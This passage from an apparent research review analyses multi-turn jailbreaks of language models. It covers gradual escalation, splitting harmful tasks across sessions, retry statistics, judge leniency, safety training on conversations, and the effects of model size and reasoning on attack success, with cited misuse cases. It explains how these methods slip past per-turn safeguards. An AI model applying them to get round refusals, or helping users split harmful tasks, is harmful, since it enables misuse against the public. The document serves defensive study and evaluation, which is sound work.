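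In conversations of three or more turns, about half the messages were enough, on average, for the attack to succeed. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the figure was 51 percent. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because replies vary between trials and the method counts the shortest sequence of messages that works, so a chance success with a short sequence lowers the average.

This weakens one explanation of gradual escalation, in which every step is needed to make the model comply. Some of the early messages probably helped the attacker work out what to ask later, but did little to make the model answer those later questions. The finding is less of a problem for the training view, because a late message without harmful wording can get past per-turn judgment with or without a long conversation before it. A safeguard that reads only the last message still misses a good deal, since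 two or three messages out of five were typically needed.

Wei and colleagues also tested how far rewards must travel backwards during training. They retrained TurnGate several times, changing only how many later rewards counted towards each decision:

Aᵢ = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rᵢ₊ₖ

Training credits each decision with only its own reward when K = 0, and with every reward until the end of the conversation when K is largest, as for Tom in the last column of the table. At TurnGate's original blocking threshold, longer windows generally did better. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers chose the best threshold for each version. The standard deviation of the overall score across windows was only 0.16 percent, and K = 0 did nearly as well as the largest K.

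Rewards for single turns were enough for TurnGate, which is consistent with the argument about Tom because those rewards draw on more than one turn. Each reward depends on the turn at which harm became possible, and the researchers could identify that turn only by following the conversation as it unfolded. TurnGate also reads the whole dialogue before each decision. It is as though a friend read Tom's entire chat and told him that the third answer was the mistake, so he would not need to carry points back from the fourth. Short reward windows can therefore be enough when the grader knows the whole conversation, but the result doesn't support using a grader that reads one turn at a time.

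### Training on conversations

The obvious remedy is to include multi-turn conversations in the safety training data. *X-Teaming* (2025) provides one of the largest public sets, XGuard-Train, with 30,000 attack conversations of about five turns each. Its developers replaced the harmful replies with refusals, which corrects those replies but not the helpful ones that led up to them. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that adding those earlier turns to the training reduced attack success further and preserved general ability. *MTSA* (2025) instead uses a reward that scores each reply based on what happens in later turns.

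Most of these methods also need harmless training examples, or the model may start refusing whenever a conversation becomes sensitive. *X-Boundary* (2025) uses two ordinary examples for every multi-turn refusal, a ratio taken from earlier work. In the comparison by Miah and colleagues, Red-Queen-Guard, which was also trained on attack conversations, had a lower attack success rate than the model trained on XGuard-Train (37.5 versus 44.4 percent), but it fully answered fewer harmless prompts (78.8 versus 87.5 percent).

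Miah and colleagues avoided most of this loss. After the first stage of their training, attacks succeeded 29.0 percent of the time and the model fully answered 90.1 percent of harmless prompts. The second stage added sensitive but harmless conversations and switched to reinforcement learning. It reduced attack success to 14.5 percent and raised the share of harmless prompts fully answered to 93.3 percent. Because both things changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the new data alone. Compared with the model before this training, the final version scored 0.3 to 1.9 points lower on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and 6.7 points higher on a fifth.

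Training on conversations can also improve how models handle single requests. *SaFeR-Steer* reports gains in both safety and helpfulness on single turns, so developers do not necessarily have to choose between the two.

The results of Fengpeng Li and colleagues challenge the view that training on conversations is indispensable. Their method uses only the 400 single requests but changes what the model learns from them. It compares the original model with a copy that researchers have altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The difference shows which words in a safe answer express the refusal, and the method also gives credit to the words that lead up to them. In unsafe answers, it targets the most telling words and their likely substitutes.

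| Llama-3.1-8B | Average success of seven multi-turn attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| Earlier single-request method (W-DOOR) | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| New method, milder setting | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| New method, default setting | 27.1% | 17.2% |

Attacks succeeded 29 percent of the time on average across five models, compared with 52 percent for the best existing method on each model. Several of the paper's figures for existing methods are identical to two decimal places for different models, which looks like a copying error and makes the exact margin less certain.

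These results still support the claim that training is at fault, because the model's underlying ability did not change. They count against the narrower claim that a model must see conversations in training to behave well in them. But the default setting tripled refusals of safe prompts, while Miah and colleagues, who did train on conversations, avoided that increase. The two papers used different attacks and judges, so their attack success rates are not directly comparable.

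### When the earlier requests are missing

Better training can only teach a model to refuse based on text it can read. If someone splits a harmful task across separate conversations, a model that sees only one harmless-looking request has no other turns from which to infer the intent.

Fengpeng Li and colleagues show mathematically that training on single requests can reduce the risk in a conversation under certain conditions. One condition is that the conversation so far conveys the same harmful intent as some request in the training data. A harmless-looking part of a task, sent in a new session, conveys no such intent, so the guarantee does not cover it either.

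In a related test, Husieva and Alvarez removed the conversation history and gave the models only the current message. Harmful and harmless conversations generally became harder to tell apart from the models' internal signals. The test did not measure refusals, but a model cannot learn to refuse based on a difference that is no longer there.

Training a model to refuse the harmless-looking parts themselves would block a very large number of people who have no harmful goal. In the earlier example of seven requests, a model that always refused one of them would turn away 3,333 people without the harmful goal for every person with it.

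Missing history should make gradual escalation less difficult to detect than decomposition, because the late messages in an escalation often reveal more of the goal. In replays by Wei and colleagues, the second half of a conversation could be enough to obtain the harmful answer, and a well-trained model might recognise the goal from that half too. If the training view is right, deleting the earlier turns should therefore remove only part of such a model's advantage against escalation, but nearly all of its advantage against decomposition.

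## The view that gradual escalation adds little beyond repeated attempts

Both views so far assume that the earlier turns of a conversation help produce the harmful answer. Sceptics think those turns may mainly give the attacker more chances. Suppose Tom lets the secret slip about one time in eight when Maria asks him outright. If she asks ten times, he will probably slip at least once, however clumsy her questions are. So if she succeeds in a ten-turn chat, it may be only because she had ten chances.

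The main statement of this position is *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025). It found that multi-turn attacks did about as well as single-turn attacks repeated several times, after allowing for the multi-turn attacker's chance to learn from each refusal and try again. The researchers ran automated attacks on versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful questions with a grader that scores how specific and useful each answer is. They also found that more reasoning effort often made attacks more successful.

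If this view is right, developers should concentrate on making models refuse single requests more reliably and on limiting retries. Training a model to track where a conversation is heading would matter less. The argument applies only to escalation, because in decomposition the model usually answers each part the first time and the attacker has no refusal to overcome.

### The arithmetic of retries

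If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that all k attempts fail. If *p* is 12 percent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 47 percent with five attempts and 72 percent with ten. A model that refuses 88 percent of harmful requests can therefore look fairly safe in a test with one attempt per goal and unsafe in a test with ten.

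The formula treats every goal as equally difficult, which exaggerates the benefit of retrying. Suppose instead that attempts succeed half the time on 20 of 100 goals and 2.5 percent of the time on the other 80. The average is still 12 percent, but the attacker achieves most of the easy goals within a few tries and uses the remaining tries on the difficult ones.

| Tries per goal | All 100 goals at 12% | 20 goals at 50%, 80 goals at 2.5% |
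|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 47% | 29% |
| 10 | 72% | 38% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this effect with repeated single-turn attacks on 159 harmful goals. They modelled how the chance of success per try varies between goals with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of goals still not achieved after *N* tries falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α is small when many goals have almost no chance of success on any one try. If α is 0.4, a value they used in a simulation, an attacker who makes ten times as many tries still fails on about 40 percent of the goals not achieved before.

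Retrying is slow, but it still works. With 1,000 tries per goal, the three single-turn methods that Feng and colleagues tested achieved between 72 and 100 percent of the goals, depending on the method, the model and the judge. One method that did worse than another on the first try had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The ranking of single-turn and multi-turn attacks could reverse in the same way, so comparing them at only one number of tries is not enough.

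Retried conversations show the same slowdown. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attack conversations and also tests several older collections. According to one of the paper's two judges, one older collection succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 1.9 percent of the time with one try and 4.4 percent within ten, while the simple formula predicts 17 percent within ten.

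### Search budget and judging

Sceptics can point to MT-JailBench, in which Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of an attacker's search budget from the other parts of an attack. They first ran five multi-turn methods with up to 50 interactions per goal, then limited each method to 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they changed the definition of success from the verdict of each method's own judge to agreement among three judges.

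| Conditions (target model GPT-5) | Average success of the five methods | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 interactions, method's own judge | 54% | 24% and 81% |
| 10 interactions, method's own judge | 37% | 15% and 65% |
| 50 interactions, three judges agree | 23% | 12% and 38% |
| 10 interactions, three judges agree | 15% | 8% and 25% |

Much of the reported success of multi-turn attacks therefore came from generous budgets and lenient judges. But the smaller budget affected some methods much more than others. On GPT-5, three of the five lost 20 to 35 percentage points. These three rely heavily on backing up, restarting or switching approaches, so extra search explains much of their success. Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, which both escalate gradually, hardly changed, at +1 and −6 points. The sceptics' explanation therefore fits elaborate search better than plain escalation.

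Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between methods under a fixed budget. Success depended most on how an attack wrote its messages and less on its rules for retrying and restarting. Wording would probably matter less if turns were only extra chances. But repeated runs of one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as a planned pool of different strategies, which suggests that repetition can replace a good deal of planning.

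These comparisons show that search matters, but none of them included a single-turn attacker with the same budget, so we can't tell from them whether ten turns of conversation work better than ten separate requests.

### Persistence compared with escalation

Li and colleagues offer the most direct reply to the sceptics. They tested three strategies on four models, using 100 harmful goals. The first was a direct request. The second, persistence, repeated the request with minor rewording after each refusal, up to ten times. The third was Foot-in-the-Door, with a limit of ten turns. The last column of the table is calculated rather than measured, by applying the retry formula to the success rate of the direct request.

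| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Gradual escalation | Formula for ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Escalation outperformed persistence by at least 35 points on every model, far more than chance could explain with 100 goals. The two strategies used similar numbers of turns, so Li and colleagues conclude that the organisation of the conversation has an effect beyond that of its length.

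A sceptic would point to the last column, where escalation did almost exactly as well on three of the four models as the formula predicts for ten independent tries at the direct request. The persistence test does not rule out the view that escalation adds little beyond repeated attempts, because its tries all took place in one conversation and so were not independent. The model could read the request it had just refused and its own refusal, which may well make another refusal more likely. A fairer test would make each direct request in a new conversation.

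However, the match with the formula is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula gives the highest success rate that repeating the same request can reach, and repetition reaches it only if all goals are equally difficult. In the earlier example with easy and difficult goals, ten tries with an average success rate of 12 percent achieved 38 percent of the goals, compared with the 71 percent that escalation achieved on GPT-4o. Ten new sessions would probably have achieved more goals than persistence but fewer than the rate the formula gives, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

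Minor rewording is also a weak form of learning. The 2025 argument concerns an attacker who uses each refusal to revise the next attempt. Such an attacker might succeed more often than either the persistence results or the formula would suggest.

The choice of judge may also have exaggerated escalation's lead. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as success. In the MT-JailBench tests on GPT-4o, the success rate of Foot-in-the-Door fell from 87 to 18 percent when three judges had to agree, the largest drop of the five methods. Li and colleagues used the same judge for all three strategies, which makes their comparison fairer, but a lenient judge would still help escalation more if it produces more borderline replies than direct requests do.

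A second experiment by Li and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They kept the number of turns fixed and varied only how the earlier messages were organised. On one of seven older open models, the success rate ranged from 24 to 96 percent. On another, it stayed between 94 and 100 percent. Because the number of turns was fixed, extra chances cannot explain the wide range on the first model.

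All four models in the table date from 2024. The results are good evidence that organisation mattered for those models, but later safety training may have changed both the success rate of direct requests and the advantage of escalation.

### Other comparisons of single and multiple turns

Song and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals, with one attempt at each. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. On the subjects where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn attacks had success rates up to 45 points higher.

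That comparison favours conversations in two ways. The attacker sends the model six messages in a six-turn conversation but only one in the single-turn attack. Song and colleagues had also built the benchmark by generating conversations, testing them on several models and keeping those that worked, so much of the retrying happened before the comparison began.

Most of the second advantage disappeared in a smaller test, which compared newly generated conversations for 50 new goals with the original one-message requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the one-message requests succeeded 8 percent of the time and conversations of two to six turns 21 percent. The figures were 8 and 15 percent on Qwen3-8B, and 14 and 17 percent on a small DeepSeek model. Conversations of seven to ten turns did not do consistently better than the shorter ones.

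The two approaches still did not use the same number of queries. According to the formula, four separate tries at 8 percent each could succeed up to 28 percent of the time, more than the 21 percent achieved by conversations of about four turns on Llama-3.1-8B. The true figure for four tries may be well below 28 percent, so the conversations could either keep or lose their lead if the number of queries were equal.

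*David vs. Goliath* (2026), in which one AI agent attacks another, reports peak success rates of 73 percent for single-turn attacks and 77 percent for attacks of up to three turns. The small difference supports the sceptics, though three turns allow little gradual escalation.

The replays by Wei and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. In more than half of the successful two-turn attacks, the second message worked just as well alone in a new session, so the first may have helped the attacker only in the way a failed attempt would. Longer attacks usually needed some of the earlier conversation.

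Results from safety training are harder for the sceptics to explain. If conversations worked mainly by giving the attacker more tries, making a model better at refusing single requests should also protect it in conversations. But most of the single-request methods that Fengpeng Li and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B made it more vulnerable in conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied a hardened model on which single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8 percent of the time and gradual escalation 54 percent. An attacker would need about 20 independent single-turn tries to match the higher rate, even if all goals were equally difficult. That figure is only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different tests with different goals and judges.

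### An experiment with equal budgets

A decisive experiment would give every attacker the same number of messages per goal, use the same goals and judge throughout, and test the leading models of late 2026. It would need four conditions.

| Attacker's method | What the model can read | What the condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, new session each time | The current request | Luck |
| Request rewritten after each refusal, new session each time | The current request | Learning from refusals |
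| Request rewritten after each refusal, one session | All earlier attempts and refusals | The effect of visible refusals |
| Gradual escalation in one session | The whole conversation | The build-up |

The sceptics predict that the second and fourth conditions will produce about equal results. The persistence test could not settle the question because it resembles the third condition. *Not All Turns Matter* uses a design close to the comparison needed. It gives single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target model as its five-turn conversations. One of the single-turn methods learns from earlier replies, while the target model sees none of the previous attempts.

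The researchers should record success after every message, since the ranking may change as more messages are allowed. They would also need more goals than most of these studies used. With 100 goals, a measured success rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, which could hide a modest benefit from gradual escalation.

Judging needs particular care because every retry gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly calls 3 percent of harmless replies harmful, it has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false success across ten harmless replies. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that measured success fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The difference disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. Their test set was small, but evaluators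 can easily guard against the problem by using a judge without random variation and having people check a sample of the successes.

If the second and fourth conditions produced equal results, developers could estimate the risk from escalation by measuring how many separate tries a model withstands. If escalation worked better, the difference would measure how much harm a model could prevent by making better use of earlier turns.

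## The view that no single conversation holds the evidence

Maria's one question gave the neighbour who recommended a bakery no reason to suspect that she was trying to find out about a party, and being cleverer would not have helped him. Researchers who hold this view apply the same reasoning to a language model that sees only one part of a task. In the earlier calculation, a single request raised the probability of a harmful goal only to 0.03 percent. That figure is correct given the available evidence, so a stronger model can't improve on it.

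### What counts as a decomposition

Pramod and colleagues also state their definition of decomposition in symbols. A user with a harmful goal *h* sends requests q₁ to qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every *i*

The symbol ∪ combines the requests, and ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish".

A plan with an openly criminal first step would satisfy this definition, as long as that step did not complete the goal. Researchers who build tests therefore add a condition about how each part looks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) requires parts that seem benign, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used three classifiers to check each part without giving them the original task or the other parts. The definition also allows all the requests to arrive in one session, as they do in Pramod and colleagues' dataset. The argument here concerns a harder case, in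 which every part looks harmless and no session contains enough of them to reveal the goal.

Reworr's unfinished draft from Palisade Research, *Decomposition as a Long-Term LLM Safety Flaw*, describes splitting a goal into parts as a way to widen the gap between what the user knows and what the model knows. If a user states a harmful goal outright, there is little doubt about it, but each part of a split goal fits a wider range of purposes, including innocent ones. Reworr compares a criminal hacker with a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems. The two do much the same work and differ mainly in what they do afterwards, which neither has to tell the model.

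Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose a service receives three requests from three accounts that it cannot connect. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers into something harmful, or three strangers might each use one answer for an ordinary purpose. If everything the service can see is the same in both cases, any safeguard has to treat the requests the same way. Longer reasoning and examining the model's internal signals don't help, because the service derives both from the same requests.

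The proof rules out certainty, but an informed guess is still possible. For example, three related requests within an hour might be more likely to have come from one person than from three strangers. And the two worlds look identical only if the attacker leaves no clues in the wording, timing or account details.

### Measuring what permitted answers reveal

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to get the model to produce a forbidden reply, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a question and will settle for working it out from replies that break no rule. Instead of attack success rate, they measure how far the replies move an inferential adversary towards the correct answer.

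Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm grows with the ratio between the two probabilities. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up confident. Without that factor, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent would count as much as a rise from 10 to 90 percent, even though an attacker at 0.9 percent still has almost no idea of the answer.

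Suppose Maria knows that her party will be at one of eight restaurants that seem equally likely to her. Three friends each answer one small question, such as one about parking or the nearest bus stop. Each answer rules out half of the remaining restaurants. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is measured in bits.

| Answers Maria has | Restaurants left | Probability she gives the right one | Total leakage |
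|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.25 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 3 bits |

Each of these answers reveals only 0.25 bits to someone who has neither of the others. Checking the three answers separately would therefore give a sum of 0.75 bits, a quarter of the true total of 3 bits. The last answer accounts for 2 of those 3 bits, but the friend who gives it sees only a question about parking.

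Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea with 744 multiple-choice questions that stood in for hazardous knowledge. Safety filters would have flagged any of them if asked directly. A small model could send up to six queries to a much larger model behind such filters. On average, splitting the questions gave the small model more information than a standard method of overcoming refusals did, and it triggered the filters less often.

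These results are weak evidence about whole harmful projects, because choosing among listed answers is much easier than carrying out a plan. The list also gave the small model a good idea of what to ask. Even so, splitting sometimes failed because the small model left out details that the larger one needed, or because the answer was a single fact that could not be broken down.

### A limit on leakage and its price

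To stop an inferential adversary, a provider has to limit the total leakage, whatever the adversary asks. In the defence Glukhov and colleagues describe, the expected leakage over any *k* questions must not exceed ε for any attacker the provider wants to guard against. The guarantee has to cover attackers with different starting knowledge, because the same answer is more useful to someone who already has the other pieces of information.

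When questions arrive in separate sessions, the defence has to handle each answer without access to the earlier sessions. The researchers prove that the leakage can then add up. If each answer leaks at most ε, and the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε. Without that independence, they can leak more.

One way to enforce a limit is to answer at random, a technique the researchers adapted from surveys on sensitive subjects. The provider gives the real answer with probability *t* and otherwise sends something harmless, such as an empty reply:

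t = ε / L

Here ε is the limit for one answer, and *L* is the most that one unprotected answer could leak. If *L* is below ε, the provider can always give the real answer.

Maria's friends could try this. An answer leaks the most, 1 bit, to somebody who has already narrowed the list to two restaurants, so *L* is 1. If the friends want three answers to leak at most 0.3 bits in total, each can leak 0.1 bits, so they can give a real answer only one time in ten. The same limit applies to people who just want to park, so the answers lose 90 percent of their usefulness. If Maria can ask 30 questions, the same total allows a real answer only one time in 100.

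This is stricter than Maria's case requires. Starting from eight restaurants, she would gain only about 0.09 bits on average from three questions answered this way. The friends have to be stricter because they don't know how much she has already learned.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a general limit on how useful any defence of this kind can be. Legitimate users can still learn a great deal about subjects that have little to do with the forbidden answer, but the more their question overlaps with it, the less they can learn. The limit therefore mainly affects legitimate users whose work is close to a dangerous subject.

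The proof covers only defences that guarantee a limit. A safeguard without that guarantee might be less demanding and still catch many careless attackers. The guarantee also depends on counting each person's questions. Someone with ten accounts gets ten times the allowance, so even this defence needs some way to link sessions.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

If permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, checking answers one at a time cannot show that a service is safe. People who hold this view conclude that safety is a property of the whole system of models, accounts and users. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that Isaac Asimov had described a similar loophole in his fictional Laws of Robotics. Several robots could together poison a person if each did something that seemed innocent to it.

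Privacy researchers once hoped to protect the people in a dataset by removing names and other identifying details, but the remaining details could still identify someone in combination. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results, usually by adding random noise. In their later paper, Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar shift in AI safety, from judging single outputs to limiting what outputs reveal together.

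The system can also include models from more than one company. Jones and colleagues showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself, and that success generally rose with the ability of either model. A stronger model can therefore make this problem worse even if it refuses every harmful request. Jones and colleagues want developers to test combinations of models and to keep reassessing models already in use, because every new release creates new combinations.

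Refusals are still useful on this view because they force an attacker who could otherwise have asked one question to divide the task, collect the answers and combine them. This takes effort and gives a monitor more to find. OpenAI already looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated interactions, according to a statement quoted by Expert Insights.

### How cleanly real attackers split their tasks

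The argument is strongest when an attacker makes no mistakes, so that every part of the task looks ordinary and nothing links one session to the next. Companies have found attackers splitting tasks, but the best-documented cases did not fully fit this description.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop malware. The model refused their direct requests, so they asked for pieces of code with legitimate uses and probably assembled the pieces elsewhere. This is an example of decomposition, but the group had already revealed its aim in the direct requests. The criminals also used only a few accounts and worked on the same code across several conversations, so their sessions could be linked. OpenAI disabled the accounts. It found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities unavailable from public sources.

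Other attackers seem to behave similarly. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI claims that its model refused nearly all openly malicious requests. Most of the requests OpenAI observed were innocuous, but the users probably misused the results elsewhere.

In September 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Fortune (2025) reported that the attackers divided the operation into small, seemingly innocent tasks. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of cyberattacks, says they also used crafted prompts and false personas to get past the safeguards, which suggests that splitting the tasks was not enough on its own. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity the same month.

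There is less evidence on splitting tasks between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that banned users increasingly seemed to use several AI models, and OpenAI's February 2026 report makes a similar point. But using several models is not the same as dividing a harmful task so that each company sees only a harmless part. One influence operation, for example, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

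In these cases, some capable attackers, including a state-sponsored group, left more evidence than the theory implies. The cases don't show how often attackers split a task perfectly, because companies can write only about the accounts they catch, and they are least likely to catch a perfect split.

The figure of 0.03 percent assumed that people with the harmful goal were three times as likely as others to send the request. If a request is so specialised that they are 300 times as likely to send it, it raises the probability that the sender has that goal from 0.01 to 2.9 percent. A stronger model with expert knowledge might recognise how unusual the request is, and use that as evidence, when a weaker model would not. Even so, about 33 of every 34 people who send it have no harmful goal, so refusing it would mainly affect innocent users.

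### The skill needed to split a task

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a user who splits up a task has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. For instance, a model will give anyone the letters of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows the forbidden text can put them in the right order.

Reworr thinks a general understanding of a harmful task is usually enough to divide it into parts, and had GPT-4 do this for 46 of 50 tasks. But dividing a task is easier than completing it. Sun and colleagues had a small model divide 491 programming tasks, sent the parts to a protected service and ran automated tests on the reassembled results. The small model always produced a valid plan, but the results worked for only 262 tasks (53 percent).

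Small failure rates add up quickly because every part has to work. If a task has four parts and each works 85 percent of the time, all four work only 52 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues allowed one attempt at each part, with no corrections, so a person who kept trying would probably do better.

The criminals in OpenAI's malware case had considerable expertise of their own. Many of their prompts required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, although they used others to automate routine work.

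Better models will probably lower this barrier. Reworr notes that the quality of a split depends on the attacker's own model, and Glukhov and colleagues expected openly available models to get better at dividing questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. Neither Anthropic source measures splitting, but both suggest that lack of expertise is becoming less of an obstacle. Attackers with better models may therefore split requests more cleanly than today's case reports show.

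## Whether larger and reasoning models do better when they see the whole conversation

If the main difficulty is recognizing the user's goal, larger models and reasoning models should have their best chance of detecting harmful intent when they can read every earlier turn. Tests of commercial models show very large differences, but most of these tests compare models that differ in several ways at once.

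### Fifteen commercial models

The broadest comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), by two researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts, one at a time. In the multi-turn test, an attacker could adapt its messages to the model's replies. The multi-turn test comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model.

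| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | +19 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 65% | 31% | −34 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 64% | 29% | −35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 24% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
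| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34% | 8% | −26 |

Multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 7.89 to 88.30 percent across the 15 models. The rates for the five Claude models were between 11 and 16 percent, although single-prompt attacks succeeded less than 4 percent of the time against each of them. A buyer who looked only at single-turn results would have had little warning of GPT-5.4's weakness in conversations and would have ranked Nova 2 Lite among the weaker models, even though it was the most resistant to multi-turn attacks.

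The results for Amazon's models don't show that a conversation protects a model. Conley and Chang chose test prompts partly for their high success rates and sorted the single-turn prompts and multi-turn attacks into different categories, so the last column may reflect different goals as well as the effect of conversation. Comparing models within one column is more reliable because they all faced the same kind of test.

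Small differences within a column still mean little. Each conversation contained about five attacks, which probably tend to succeed or fail together, but the published margins of error are calculated as if they were independent. For a model with a success rate of 25 percent, the margin is about 4 points if all 466 attacks are independent, but about 9 points if only the roughly 97 conversations are independent.

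Cisco also has an interest in the overall conclusion. In a blog post about the study, it argues that models need outside protection, such as monitoring, and mentions its own product, AI Defense. The study tested models without the filters and product instructions that companies normally add, so attacks may have succeeded more often than they would against the finished products. Neither point obviously favours one model over another.

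Attack success depended far more on the model than on the style of attack. Conley and Chang sorted the attacks into five strategies, whose average success rates ranged from 20 percent for gradual escalation to 30 percent for role-play. Within every strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

### Size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Before the recent tests of conversations, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied how size affects resistance to attacks in single messages (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024). They tested two families of open models, Pythia up to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 up to 14 billion. Most tasks were simple classification, such as recognising spam, and the attacker added text to make the model choose the wrong answer.

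The researchers counted only cases that a model had handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a small model's ordinary mistakes would have been counted as vulnerability to the attack.

Larger models were sometimes harder to fool. When models judged film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But when they classified spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when they compared the lengths of words.

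Size had a more consistent effect in models trained to resist. Howe and colleagues also gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training, and resistance improved with each increase in size. They think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. Their experiments with adversarial training (training a model on attacks) support that explanation, since larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same resistance, although they used more computation.

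At every model size, an attacker who doubled the computation used for attacks gained more than a defender who doubled the computation used for adversarial training. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if models become large enough. These results come from single-message attacks on models that are now several generations old. If they also hold for conversations, size will help mainly when developers also train models on conversations.

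Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, examined whether model size affects resistance to attacks carried out through conversation. The study tested ten models from eight companies, ranging from 12 billion to 1 trillion parameters. An automated attacker pursued 100 harmful goals against each model and could run several conversations at once for the same goal. It achieved 96 to 100 of the goals against each of six models, including the smallest, Gemma 3 12B, and Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters.

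Young calculated a correlation of −0.12 between size and attack success, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean a larger model always did better. The data are too limited to support Young's firm conclusion that size does not predict resistance. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Six of the scores were also so close to the maximum that size had little room to make a difference, and the companies had trained their models differently.

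Comparing models from the same company removes some of those differences. The table combines the two studies, which used different tests, so only results in the same row are comparable.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (Conley and Chang) | Nano: 13% | Mini: 12% | GPT-5.4: 25% |
| Claude 4.5 (Conley and Chang) | Haiku: 14% | Sonnet: 13% | Opus: 11% |
| Amazon Nova (Conley and Chang) | Micro: 31% | None tested | Lite: 29% |
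| gpt-oss (Young) | 20 billion: 78% | None tested | 120 billion: 73% |

In three of the four families, the largest model did slightly better, but by too little to rule out chance. The full GPT-5.4 did about 12 points worse than its two smaller versions, which is more than chance would easily explain. OpenAI may have trained the smaller versions differently. They may also have been less able to produce what the attacker wanted, since an attack fails if the model tries to help but gives a useless answer.

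To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes of one model using the same data, safety training and reasoning settings, then attack each with the same number of messages. The developer would also need a version of each size without safety training, to check that it could carry out the harmful goals. The developer would have to leave out goals that the smallest model couldn't carry out, much as Howe and colleagues left out cases that a model got wrong before the attack.

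### Reasoning

Conley and Chang's cleanest comparison uses Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model they tested both with and without reasoning. With the rest of the test unchanged, turning reasoning on reduced multi-turn attack success from 88.30 to 43.47 percent, a drop of 44.83 percentage points. Even if only the conversations are treated as independent observations, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

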